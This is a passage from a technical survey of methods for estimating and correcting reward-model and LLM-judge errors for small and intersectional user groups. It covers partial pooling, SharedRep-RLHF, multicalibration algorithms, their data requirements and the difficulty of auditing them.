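Epidemiologists use a related method, MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy), that does pool the combinations. It treats each combination, such as women over 65 with low incomes, as a group in a multilevel model. The analyst first fits the model without attribute effects, to split the variation into differences between groups and differences between people within them. The analyst then adds a separate effect for each attribute and attributes the remaining variation between groups to interactions. If the variance between groups falls from 100 to 25 squared percentage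 points, the separate effects explain 75% of it, and the remaining standard deviation is 5 points, the τ of the worked example. The model also gives a pooled estimate of each group's interaction. Pooling should limit false alarms, though MAIHDA still produced them in nearly all of Rahul and colleagues' data sets with rounded answers.

### Borrowing data during training

Developers can apply the same idea when they train reward models. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. If that group is also small, its reward model has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, instead learn a set of shared traits from everyone's data, and a set of weights for each group that says how much each trait matters to it:

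score for group u = w₁ × trait 1 + w₂ × trait 2 + …

A trait is a learned score for some property of an answer, which might be brevity or correctness. The minority's own pairs are then needed only to estimate the minority's weights on the traits. In one experiment there were two such weights.

The researchers prove a bound on the error of each group's reward model that depends on the size of the whole dataset but not on the size of the group. This can't be right in general, because there would be no way to determine the weights for a group with no data. But learning a few weights for a small group plausibly takes much less data than learning a whole reward model.

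The experiments use two simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority prefers short ones, while the minority cares mostly that they are positive and somewhat that they are short. For mathematics, both groups want correct answers, but the majority gives more weight to brevity and the minority to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows how well the final language model's answers satisfied the minority. If both groups' preferences were known perfectly, the scores would be about 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

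| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not run | not run | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared traits helped at every minority share for reviews, but only up to 10% for mathematics, where the groups' main preferences conflict. Borrowing should help less as a group's own data grow, but some of the pattern is probably luck in training. The mathematics score with separate models was lower at 5% than at 1%, despite five times as much minority data, and the score with shared traits was highest when the minority was smallest.

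Neither experiment includes a group defined by combined attributes. When a minority supplies 1% of the data, the traits mostly reflect the majority's choices. If people with two attributes care about something that nobody else does, the model may never learn a trait for it, and no choice of weights could then represent their preference.

### When a group differs from its prediction

The same difficulty affects every form of pooling toward an additive prediction. Suppose the true error rate in the worked example is 45%. Over many samples of 20 pairs, the pooled estimate would average 30.6%, more than 14 points too low. The group's own average would center on 45% but typically be off by 11 points in any one sample. If the true rate instead equaled the prediction of 27%, the pooled estimate would typically be off by only 2 points, compared with 10 for the group's own average. With these assumptions,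 pooling is more accurate until the group's true rate passes about 40%, so it is the less accurate method for an auditor looking for severe interactions.

Intervals based on the same assumptions don't solve this. The 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from about 22% to 39%, so it excludes the true rate of 45%.

The distortion is worse when interactions are rare, because the method pulls an unusual group's estimate closer to its prediction when the other groups fit the additive model well. Suppose there are 100 groups with 20 pairs each. In 99 of them the true rate matches the prediction exactly, and in one it is 18 points higher than predicted. The standard deviation of the true gaps, τ, is then only 1.8 points. If the auditor uses this value, the unusual group's pooled estimate will be 27.6%.

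It is reasonable, however, for the method to discount a high error rate measured on only 20 pairs. At a true rate of 27%, nine or more errors in 20 pairs occur by chance about 6% of the time, so about six of 100 ordinary groups would look this bad. An auditor who relied on each group's own average would report all six as badly served. Pooling correctly lowers the estimates for these six, but it also wrongly lowers the estimate for a group whose true error rate is high, and 20 pairs are too few to distinguish that group from the others.

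One response is to test whether the additive model fits. Herlihy and colleagues do this by comparing a regression that contains only the separate effects of each attribute with one that also contains interactions. They applied the test to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. The test supported an interaction between race and gender when they treated the recordings as independent, but only separate effects when they first averaged over each speaker's recordings. They note that an interaction could still exist.

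On artificial data, the test detected an interaction that lowered the outcome by 27 points for white middle-aged patients, but it also falsely reported one between age and race when only the number of diagnoses mattered. A test of all groups together can also easily miss a single exception. In the example with 100 groups, it would reject the additive model about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if every group fitted the model perfectly.

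An auditor can also vary τ and show how much the answer depends on it. For the group with 9 errors in 20 pairs, the results are:

| Assumed τ | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27.7% | 24% to 32% |
| 5 points | 30.6% | 22% to 39% |
| 10 points | 36.0% | 22% to 50% |
| 20 points | 41.4% | 24% to 59% |
| No pooling | 45.0% | 25% to 65% |

A more realistic prior might place most groups close to their predictions and a few far away. Suppose τ is 5 points for 95% of groups and 20 points for the rest. The estimate then rises only from 30.6% to 31.3%, because 20 pairs are weak evidence that this group has the larger τ.

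The simplest safeguard is to report the pooled estimate and the group's own average side by side. A reader who sees only the pooled estimate of 30.6% would probably not investigate further. Including the group's own average of 45% lets the reader see where more data would be useful. If 60 more pairs from new people kept the observed rate at 45%, the group's own interval would run from about 34% to 56%, which excludes the prediction of 27%. The pooled estimate would still be only 36% if τ stayed at 5 points.

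## Multicalibration, or accurate probabilities for many overlapping groups at once

Partial pooling estimates how badly a reward model performs on a small group, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Multicalibration is a standard for those probabilities, with an algorithm that corrects a model until it meets the standard. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for predictions about individuals, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The standard applies to a list of groups that may overlap in any way, such as women, people over 65, and women over 65.

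### What the definition requires

For a reward model, each case is a preference pair judged by one person. Let x be the model's predicted probability that this person prefers answer A, and let p be the true probability, given everything the model could know about the case. An auditor chooses a list of groups and a tolerance α. Two standards are then possible:

multiaccuracy: for every group, |average of (x − p) in the group| ≤ α

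multicalibration: for every group and every predicted value v, |average of (x − p) among the group's cases with x = v| ≤ α

Multiaccuracy only requires the average prediction in each group to match the group's average outcome. Multicalibration also requires this match at each predicted value, so among the cases in a group with a prediction of 60%, the outcome should occur about 60% of the time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow the error to exceed the tolerance on a fraction α of each group, because some predicted values will have too few cases to check.

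Suppose a reward model compares direct answers with cautious ones, and the auditor lists four groups: men, women, people under 65 and people over 65. The last three columns show what models that meet different standards might predict:

| | Share of users | Truly prefer the direct answer | Calibrated overall | Multiaccurate | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 40% | 70% | 66% | 74% | 70% |
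| Women under 65 | 40% | 70% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Men over 65 | 10% | 70% | 66% | 54% | 70% |
| Women over 65 | 10% | 30% | 66% | 46% | 30% |

The model that predicts 66% for everybody is perfectly calibrated overall, since 66% of all users prefer the direct answer, but its prediction is 36 percentage points too high for women over 65. The multiaccurate model has the right average for each of the four listed groups. However, its predictions are the same as the additive ones, so they are still 16 points too high for women over 65 and 16 points too low for men over 65. It fails the stricter standard because the women for whom it predicts 46% prefer the direct answer 30% of the time.

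### How the algorithm corrects a model

The algorithm starts with any set of predictions and sorts them into narrow bands. It looks for a group and a band in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, skipping combinations with too few cases. It shifts all the predictions in that combination by the difference, limits the results to between 0% and 100%, and searches again. When it finds no more violations, it replaces the predictions in each band with their average and stops.

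Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a version that always corrects the combination with the largest product of share and squared gap. Applied to the model that predicts 66% for everyone, its first two rounds are:

| | True probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 70% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
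| Women under 65 | 70% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Men over 65 | 70% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Women over 65 | 30% | 66% | 50% | 30% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0144 | 0.0093 | 0.0053 |

In round 1, the worst violation is among people over 65, who prefer the direct answer 50% of the time, so the algorithm lowers the prediction for them by 16 points, to 50%. This increases the error for men over 65 from 4 points to 20. In round 2, the 50% band contains only people over 65, and the prediction for the women in it is 20 points too high, so the algorithm lowers it to 30%. Round 3 raises the prediction for the men in that band to 70%, and round 4 raises the prediction for everyone under 65 from 66% to 70%.

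A correction can therefore hurt some people, and it can undo part of an earlier correction for an overlapping group. The process still ends because every round reduces the mean squared error. If the average gap in a combination is d, shifting a prediction x by d changes its squared error by

(p − x)² − (p − x − d)² = 2d(p − x) − d²

The average of p − x in the combination is d, so the average improvement there is 2d² − d² = d². Over the whole population, the error falls by d² times the combination's share, which in round 1 is 0.16² × 20% = 0.0051. If the algorithm ignores gaps below 5 points and combinations below 1% of cases, each round reduces the error by at least 0.05² × 1% = 0.000025. A model that starts by predicting 50% for everything has an error of at most 0.25, so the algorithm needs at most 10,000 rounds. In practice the algorithm uses estimated frequencies instead of true ones,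 and for that case Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a smaller guaranteed improvement per round.

They also prove that correcting an existing model this way barely reduces its accuracy, and that large changes to its predictions are improvements. This makes multicalibration attractive to developers, because many other fairness requirements do reduce accuracy.

In the example, the algorithm corrected women over 65 although nobody had listed them as a group. That was partly luck, because round 1 had put people over 65 in a band of their own. In Kearns and colleagues' gerrymandering example, only Black men and white women get a positive label, so a model that predicts 50% for everyone is exactly right for each race and each sex. If only those groups were listed, the algorithm would stop immediately, even though the prediction is 50 points off for all four combinations of race and sex. An auditor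 who wants to check combined groups therefore has to list them.

### What the guarantee is worth to a small group

The definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measures the error inside each group. A tolerance of 5 points applies to women over 65 just as it does to all women, if the group is larger than a minimum share chosen in advance. Groups below the minimum get no guarantee, and lowering the minimum increases the amount of data the algorithm needs.

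Many later papers weight the error by the size of the group instead. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, add up the gaps over all predicted values, counting each gap in proportion to the share of the population it affects. If the group share is p, their measure equals p times the calibration error inside the group. To find out what a bound promises the group's members, one has to divide it by p:

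| Group share | Error inside the group that a weighted bound of 0.01 allows | Weighted bound needed to guarantee 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 0.025 |
| 10% | 10 points | 0.005 |
| 2% | 50 points | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 500 points | 0.0001 |

A weighted bound of 0.01 does not limit the error for a group with a 0.2% share, because a probability can be off by at most 100 percentage points, which is only 0.002 after weighting. A developer could therefore truthfully report a multicalibration error below 0.01 for a model that is wrong about every member of that group.

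Detommaso and colleagues include the division in their definition, which requires each group's average squared gap to be below α/p, where p is the group's share. Because the gap is squared, α has to be even smaller. Guaranteeing a typical gap below 5 points in a group with a 0.2% share requires an α of 0.000005.

A third convention lies between these two. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) sorts a group's cases by predicted probability, keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions, and divides the distance between the total's highest and lowest points by the number of cases, which avoids having to choose bins. It then weights each group's result roughly by the square root of the group's share of the data and reports the largest. On this scale, a value of 0.01 still allows an error of about 22 points in a group with a 0.2% share. The weighting is justified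 because without it, the largest value comes mainly from small groups that look miscalibrated by chance. The metric therefore identifies the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration, which isn't necessarily the group with the largest calibration error.

### From confidence scores to preference judgments

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The standard multicalibration algorithm overfitted its calibration data. On all six question sets, it had a higher squared error on new data than a simple method that corrected each band and ignored groups.

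They therefore used wider bands and stopped making corrections when the error on held-out data stopped falling or when the next combination to correct was too small. The repaired version beat the simple method on five of the six sets, though by small margins. Stopping when combinations get too small keeps noise out of the model, but it also means that the smallest groups may never be corrected.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon describe MCGrad, a newer algorithm from Tax and colleagues, which trains a simple model in each round with the previous round's prediction as an extra input. The model can learn, for example, that predictions near 70% are too high for long answers, so MCGrad doesn't have to divide the predictions into bands after each round. They also cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration sometimes produced better-calibrated groups than explicit multicalibration,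 because explicit multicalibration has to set some training data aside.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses MCGrad to correct preference predictions. A language model judge reads a prompt and two answers, then gives its confidence that a person would prefer the first. MCGrad adjusts this confidence using pairs with known human choices. Its inputs are the original confidence and a compressed numerical summary of how the two answers differ. This is close to correcting a reward model, which also produces a probability that one answer beats the other.

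The groups in the study are kinds of pairs, not kinds of users. They depend on which answer the judge saw first, which answer was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. The paper proves a bound on the error that remains in any group g within a band B of confidence values:

error ≤ [ατ + P(B) × (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and B)

ατ is the calibration error the algorithm allows. λ is the part of the judge's error that the numerical summary doesn't capture, and φ is the part of group membership that it doesn't capture. ψ measures how poorly the algorithm approximates the group from the summary, and χ measures how much visible error remains. Because these terms multiply, the bound can be small even if the algorithm can't identify who is in the group, as long as it can detect the pattern of errors.

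If the developer names the group by adding membership as an input, φ and ψ become zero, leaving only ατ / P(g and B). This term still divides by the share of all pairs that are in both the group and the band, so the bound is looser for small groups. With α at 0.01 and a fifth of a named group's pairs in the band, the bound can be about 6 points for a group with 20% of all pairs and about 56 points for one with 0.2%.

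The researchers tested the method on five datasets. The table shows the error for the length groups, on the scale of Guy and colleagues, and the judge's accuracy:

| Dataset | Pairs | Error, original judge | Error, corrected | Error, groups named | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63% | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63% | 68% |
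| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79% | 81% |

Across datasets, the median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the competing methods achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the length error by a further 32% on average, but made little difference for model family, which the algorithm could already infer from the answers with about 98% accuracy. The gains were smallest on MT-Bench, which has only 709 pairs.

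The position and family figures probably overstate what the method does for groups. On ArenaExpl, the original judge has exactly the same error (16.11%) for position, for family and for 1,000 automatically generated groups. On PPE, all three errors are 15.01%. This would happen if the largest miscalibration was for the set of all pairs, which the metric of Guy and colleagues counts as one of the groups. Much of the improvement could then come from correcting the judge's overall confidence. The length result is more convincing because the method's error there was at least 27% lower than that of the best of the other calibration methods, which included two that made a single correction for all pairs.

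Errors in combinations of attributes are another reason to correct many groups at once. The researchers also measured the largest error across the position, length and family groups and their intersections, such as longer answers that came from the judge's own family and that the judge saw first. The multicalibrated judge had the lowest such error on all five datasets. On RewardBench, a method designed to remove position bias had the lowest position error (6.1%), but its largest error across the groups and intersections was 11.7%, compared with 7.3% for the multicalibrated judge.

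Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The paper's theoretical explanation is that when the correction moves a confidence across 50% and so reverses the judge's choice, multicalibration implies that most such reversals are right, apart from the tolerated error. But the algorithm also learns from up to 59,000 human choices and uses information about the answers that the judge's confidence doesn't contain, so some of the gain may come from training a better preference predictor. Log loss also fell, but temperature scaling, which multiplies all the judge's log-odds by the same factor, would have given about two-thirds of that improvement.

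The paper warns that its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, whose errors are also harder to estimate, and that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. Both warnings apply more to women over 65 than to long answers, which make up a large share of any dataset.

### Groups the model can't identify

A developer can define groups by anything about the prompt, the answers or the user, but Detommaso and colleagues point out that the system must be able to determine which groups a case belongs to when it makes the prediction. It can always measure an answer's length, but it usually can't determine the user's age, because a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. If a dataset records annotators' ages, an auditor can use it to measure the error for women over 65, but the released model can't apply a correction for that group without a way to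 identify its members.

The bound in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* partly addresses this problem, because the algorithm has to detect the pattern of errors, not the group itself. If a reward model mispredicts older women mainly on questions about widows' pensions, correcting its predictions on all such questions will help them. In the paper's most striking example, on the PKU dataset, the algorithm reduced position error from 12.3% to 2.8%, although a model trained to guess the position groups did no better than chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups may have been arbitrary on that dataset. They were based on the alphabetical order of the names of the models that wrote the answers, and in PKU the same model wrote both answers. If the groups were arbitrary, a general correction would have been enough.

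Another option is to use a proxy group, made up of the people a classifier guesses are members. Bharti and colleagues developed versions of multiaccuracy and multicalibration for proxy groups in 2025. Suppose a reward model's predictions are 40 points too high for women over 65 and right for everyone else. A classifier that guesses membership from the wording of prompts flags 60% of the women over 65 and an equal number of other people. The average gap in the proxy group is 20 points, so the algorithm lowers every prediction for that group by 20. The flagged women's predictions are now 20 points too high, the missed women's are still 40 points too high, and the other flagged people's are 20 points too low. The average error for women over 65 falls from 40 points to 28.

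The correction reduces the total squared error, but that alone does not settle whether it is acceptable, because it also treats people who only write like older women as if they shared older women's tastes. Asking users directly would be more accurate and transparent, though some would decline to answer.

### One probability for opposed preferences

If two groups have different preferences on the same pair, no single probability can be calibrated for both. This problem is harder than the one with widows' pensions, because here the text contains no pattern of errors to find.

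*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that this can happen to a model that looks perfect overall. Suppose a group making up 2% of users always prefers answer A, and everyone else prefers it 49% of the time. The average is 50%, so a model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is 50 percentage points too low for every member of the group. The algorithm finds no error to correct if it can't distinguish the group from other users.

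Under the original definition, this model has made no mistake, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the true probability relative to the information available to the algorithm. They consider it unreasonable to demand accuracy for groups that can be identified only after the outcomes are known. This is a fair defense of the algorithm, but it is less useful for defending a chatbot developer, who could collect the missing information and has chosen not to.

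The most direct remedy is to give the model information that distinguishes users, such as their stated attributes or a few of their earlier choices. Earlier choices have the advantage of also distinguishing women over 65 who like direct answers from those who don't.

A developer who can't or doesn't want to identify users could still represent the disagreement. As Thies and colleagues explain, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward functions whose combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' choices. If 68% of people prefer the direct answer, about 68% of the functions should score it higher. A chatbot could use this to detect contested questions and offer both kinds of answer. But it can't tell from the functions which users are in the other 32%, so it can't choose the right answer for a particular person.

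### Well calibrated and uninformative

A reward model can be calibrated for every group of users without learning anything about their preferences. Suppose it gives every answer the same score, so that it predicts 50% for every pair. If an auditor enters each pair in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half the time among women over 65 and in any other group of users, so the model passes every test of multicalibration on those groups.

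Real reward models show a milder form of the problem. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed some of the human preference labels in the training data. With 30% of the labels reversed on one dataset, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the reversed labels moved the models' predictions toward 50% and so reduced overconfidence. Accuracy on that dataset fell only slightly, to between 93% and 95% of its peak for the four base models tested. A developer who looked only at calibration error would have concluded that the data with reversed labels were better.

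Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of ordinary reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the benchmark, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. These results are averages over all the test pairs.

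An auditor can guard against uninformative predictions by reporting a measure of accuracy alongside the calibration error. Detommaso and colleagues use the fact that the mean squared error is the sum of the squared calibration error and the variation that the predictions leave unexplained. On pairs where 80% of people prefer the same answer, a model that correctly predicts 80% and one that always predicts 50% both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a mean squared error of 0.16 and the second has one of 0.25.

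A longer list of groups also helps if some groups are defined partly by the answers. For example, one group might contain the pairs in which a woman over 65 compares a shorter answer with a longer one and the shorter one comes first. A constant prediction of 50% fails for this group if these women have any general preference about length. But each added condition makes the group smaller, so the auditor gets a more demanding test with fewer cases.

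### Probabilities that match faulty labels

Multicalibration makes predictions agree with the recorded choices, including any mistakes in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it doesn't address unfair data. Suppose 75% of women over 65 prefer the direct answer, but 20% of their choices are recorded in reverse. The recorded rate is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. A perfectly multicalibrated model will predict 65%, and that prediction will pass a calibration test based on the same records.

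If the reversals are random, the auditor can correct for them by showing people some pairs twice. With 20% of choices reversed, two judgments of the same pair would disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time because of the reversals. The auditor can work out the 20% from this disagreement rate, then correct the observed 65% to (65% − 20%) / (1 − 2 × 20%) = 75%. The developer can then calibrate the model to the corrected figure. If the group has only a few people, though, the estimated reversal rate will be rough.

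Asking annotators the same questions again won't reveal that the labels consistently describe the wrong people's preferences. If older women write the prompts but younger annotators judge the answers, a developer can multicalibrate a reward model on "prompts from women over 65" and get accurate probabilities of what the younger annotators prefer. The labels may look reliable because the annotators give the same answer every time. But if older women would choose differently, more of these labels will only make the model's estimates of the younger annotators' preferences more precise.

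## The data and computation that multicalibration requires

Accurate labels from the right people help only if there are enough of them, and the number needed depends on whether the task is to train a multicalibrated reward model or to check an existing one. A developer training a model can choose its predictions, whereas an auditor has to work with the predictions that somebody else's model makes. Training usually takes more data, but checking can take more computation.

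Most theorems about how much data multicalibration requires use the size-weighted error, which weights each gap by the share of the population it affects. The tolerance ε is the largest total of these weighted gaps allowed for any group. The theorems describe how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, but they omit constant factors and usually logarithms, so the figures below are only rough orders of magnitude.

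### Training with a list of groups

Overall calibration takes little data, because a model can achieve it by always predicting the average. Estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or 400 if ε is 0.05. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ examples, or 8,000 for the same ε, and that no method can do better in general. By the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about 1/ε⁷, or more than a billion.

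The proof that 1/ε³ examples are necessary uses a deliberately difficult population, in which preference pairs come in m equally common kinds. The share of people who prefer answer A rises from one kind to the next, but each share is about 1/m above or below where it would be if the shares rose evenly, and the developer doesn't know which. A model could pass a test of overall calibration by giving neighboring kinds the same prediction, because the errors would cancel.

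The groups in the proof prevent this. Since the staircase only rises, any predicted value is too high for every step to the left of some point and too low for every step to the right. A fairly small number of overlapping groups can approximate every such split, so errors on the two sides no longer cancel. A multicalibrated model therefore needs nearly the right height for nearly every step. Finding out whether one step is 1/m too high or too low takes about m² examples, so all m steps take about m³. The proof sets m to about 1/ε, which gives a total of about 1/ε³ examples.

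A short, fixed list of groups avoids the problem. For example, women, people over 65 and people with low incomes divide the population into at most 2³ = 8 cells, one for each combination of memberships. A model that predicts each cell's average is multicalibrated for all three groups, and estimating those averages takes about 8/ε² examples, or 3,200 when ε = 0.05. The staircase proof does not apply here because it requires a list of groups that gets longer as ε shrinks.

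Although k groups can create 2ᵏ cells, demographic groups create far fewer, because a person's sex and age determine whether they belong to a group such as "women over 65". The five attributes in the earlier PRISM example have 360 combinations, so there are at most 360 cells, however many groups an auditor builds from them. Predicting cell averages takes about 360/ε² examples, which is less than 1/ε³ when ε is below 1/360. A model that predicts only these averages would be calibrated, but it would be useless as a reward model because it would ignore the prompt and the answers.

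Adding groups to the list requires little extra data. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a method that needs about (1/ε + ln N)/ε² examples for N groups. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, that is about 10,600 examples for 738 groups and 13,500 for a million. The method needs so few partly because it weights errors by group size, so at this tolerance it guarantees nothing for groups with less than 5% of the population.

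Their main result concerns fixed predictions. Earlier methods that needed only 1/ε³ examples produced models with random predictions, so two identical cases could get different probabilities. Noarov and Roth give an example showing why a developer can't simply make the random choices once and keep them. In terms of preference pairs, suppose that half of all comparisons concern pair 1, on which nobody prefers answer A, and half concern pair 2, on which everybody does. For pair 1, the model predicts 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For pair 2, it predicts 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. When the model predicts 1/3, two-thirds of the cases are pair 1, so people prefer A a third of the time. The same reasoning applies when it predicts 2/3, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If the developer draws one prediction for each pair and keeps it, the calibration error is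 at least 1/6.

The method first estimates how often people choose A on pairs that recur in the data, and then allows only predictions near that estimate. This leaves little randomness for frequent pairs. For rare pairs, the errors from fixing the random choices largely cancel. Producing a fixed model this way takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for the best earlier method. Reward models normally give the same answer the same score every time, so fixed predictions are the relevant case.

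A developer can also save data by settling for a weaker guarantee. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study models that are calibrated overall and multiaccurate, meaning right on average in each group. For fairly short lists of groups, this takes about 1/ε^2.5 examples with random predictions and 1/ε^(8/3) with fixed ones, so randomness does save data here. Models that predict several linked quantities, such as the average of people's scores and the spread around it, need more data. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) find that each additional quantity multiplies the requirement by about 1/ε.

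### Groups too numerous to list

Many methods work through the groups one by one, which is impossible if the groups are, for example, all those that a small decision tree could define from a user's attributes and the wording of the prompt. The usual alternative is an optimization routine called an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle. The developer gives it cases with positive and negative weights, and it returns the group that best separates the positively weighted cases from the negatively weighted ones.

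*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a training method that uses only an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle and needs about d/ε³ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the groups are by the largest number of cases they can divide in every possible way. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ examples. With unlimited computation, a developer could work through a representative list of the groups and need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. If d is 100 and ε is 0.05, working through the list takes about 48,000 examples and the oracle method takes about 800,000.

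Okoroafor proves that a developer who can't list the groups can't avoid this extra requirement when d is at least about 1/ε. The proof uses a collection with a few revealing groups among a vast number of random ones. Whatever weights the developer submits, some random group fits them at least as well as the revealing ones do, so the routine never returns a revealing group. The developer then has to learn from labels what a full list would have shown. The proof applies only when the developer can access the groups solely through the routine, and it doesn't show that any explicitly described collection of groups is this difficult.

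| Training goal | Examples, roughly | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Overall calibration and correct group averages, random predictions | 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 |
| The same with fixed predictions | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration with a list of groups | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration of an average and its spread | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration with only an optimization routine, d = 100 | d/ε³ | 800,000 |

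### Checking a model that somebody else trained

An auditor with a list of groups can calculate the error for each one in time proportional to the length of the list. This becomes difficult when the groups are combinations of many attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3³⁰ groups, or about 200 trillion. The main obstacle is finding the worst group. Kearns and colleagues point out that data is a smaller obstacle, because the number of examples needed to estimate all the size-weighted gaps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

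Finding a group that a classifier treats differently is provably equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts yes-or-no labels better than guessing, even if no rule predicts them perfectly. The proof uses the classifier's decisions as the labels. Suppose a classifier gives a positive decision to half of all people, but to 80% of a group that makes up 20% of the population. Someone who guesses "positive" for members of the group and "negative" for everyone else will be right 62% of the time. Conversely, any rule based on people's attributes that is right more than 50% of the time picks out people whom the classifier treats differently. A fast method for either problem would therefore solve the other. An auditor of a reward model can do the same with ranking errors as the labels.

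Computer scientists believe that no fast method for agnostic learning works on all data, even when the rules are simple combinations such as "female and over 65 and retired". So there is probably no program that can quickly check any model and always find a mistreated group if one exists. Ordinary learning methods may still find such groups in real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search among groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes in a data set on communities and crime.

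In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) object that these shortcuts come with no guarantee, so an auditor who finds nothing can't conclude that the model is fair. This matters most for small groups. If the group in the example made up 0.2% of the population instead of 20%, the guessing rule would be right 50.12% of the time, and a learning method could easily miss it.

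Hsu and colleagues found a fast method that is guaranteed to work if people's attributes follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and each group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above the average. Each of these groups contains half the population, so the guarantee doesn't cover small combined groups. It also doesn't cover attributes like sex and religion, which don't follow a bell curve. If the cutoff can be anywhere, so that groups can be smaller, the researchers prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no fast method can guarantee useful results, even for bell-shaped data.

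### Why checking can be harder than training

Multicalibration makes the auditor's search harder still, because a group's error is a sum of absolute gaps, one for each predicted value. The optimization routine can only maximize a single weighted sum, so the auditor first has to choose, for each predicted value, whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. There are about a million combinations of these choices with 20 predicted values, and more than 10³⁰ with 100.

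Okoroafor proves that this difficulty cannot be avoided in general. The proof starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Even getting close to the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Okoroafor turns each point of the network into a predicted value, so that a pattern of too-high and too-low predictions corresponds to a division of the points. A fast and fairly precise estimate of the multicalibration error would then give a fast and fairly precise answer to MAX-CUT.

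This result holds even for collections of groups on which the optimization routine is very fast. A developer can use the same routine to train a multicalibrated model for these groups efficiently, because training doesn't require measuring the error of an arbitrary model. The training method chooses predictions that keep the error small at each step, while an auditor may receive a model whose errors form a pattern that is hard to measure. A developer who used such a method could therefore have good reason to trust the model, even if an outsider can't quickly confirm from the predictions alone that its error is small.

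If the model has m predicted values, an auditor can get a rougher estimate from fewer than 4m well-chosen patterns. This estimate is too low by a factor of at most √m. For 20 predicted values, the auditor runs the routine fewer than 80 times, and an estimate of 0.01 means that the true error is at most about 0.045, apart from sampling error.

The auditor can instead check a stricter standard called swap multicalibration. The ordinary error is the largest total for any single group over all predicted values. The swap error allows a different group at each value, such as older women at 60% and young men at 70%. The auditor can therefore check each value separately, which takes only two runs of the routine per value, or 40 runs for 20 values.

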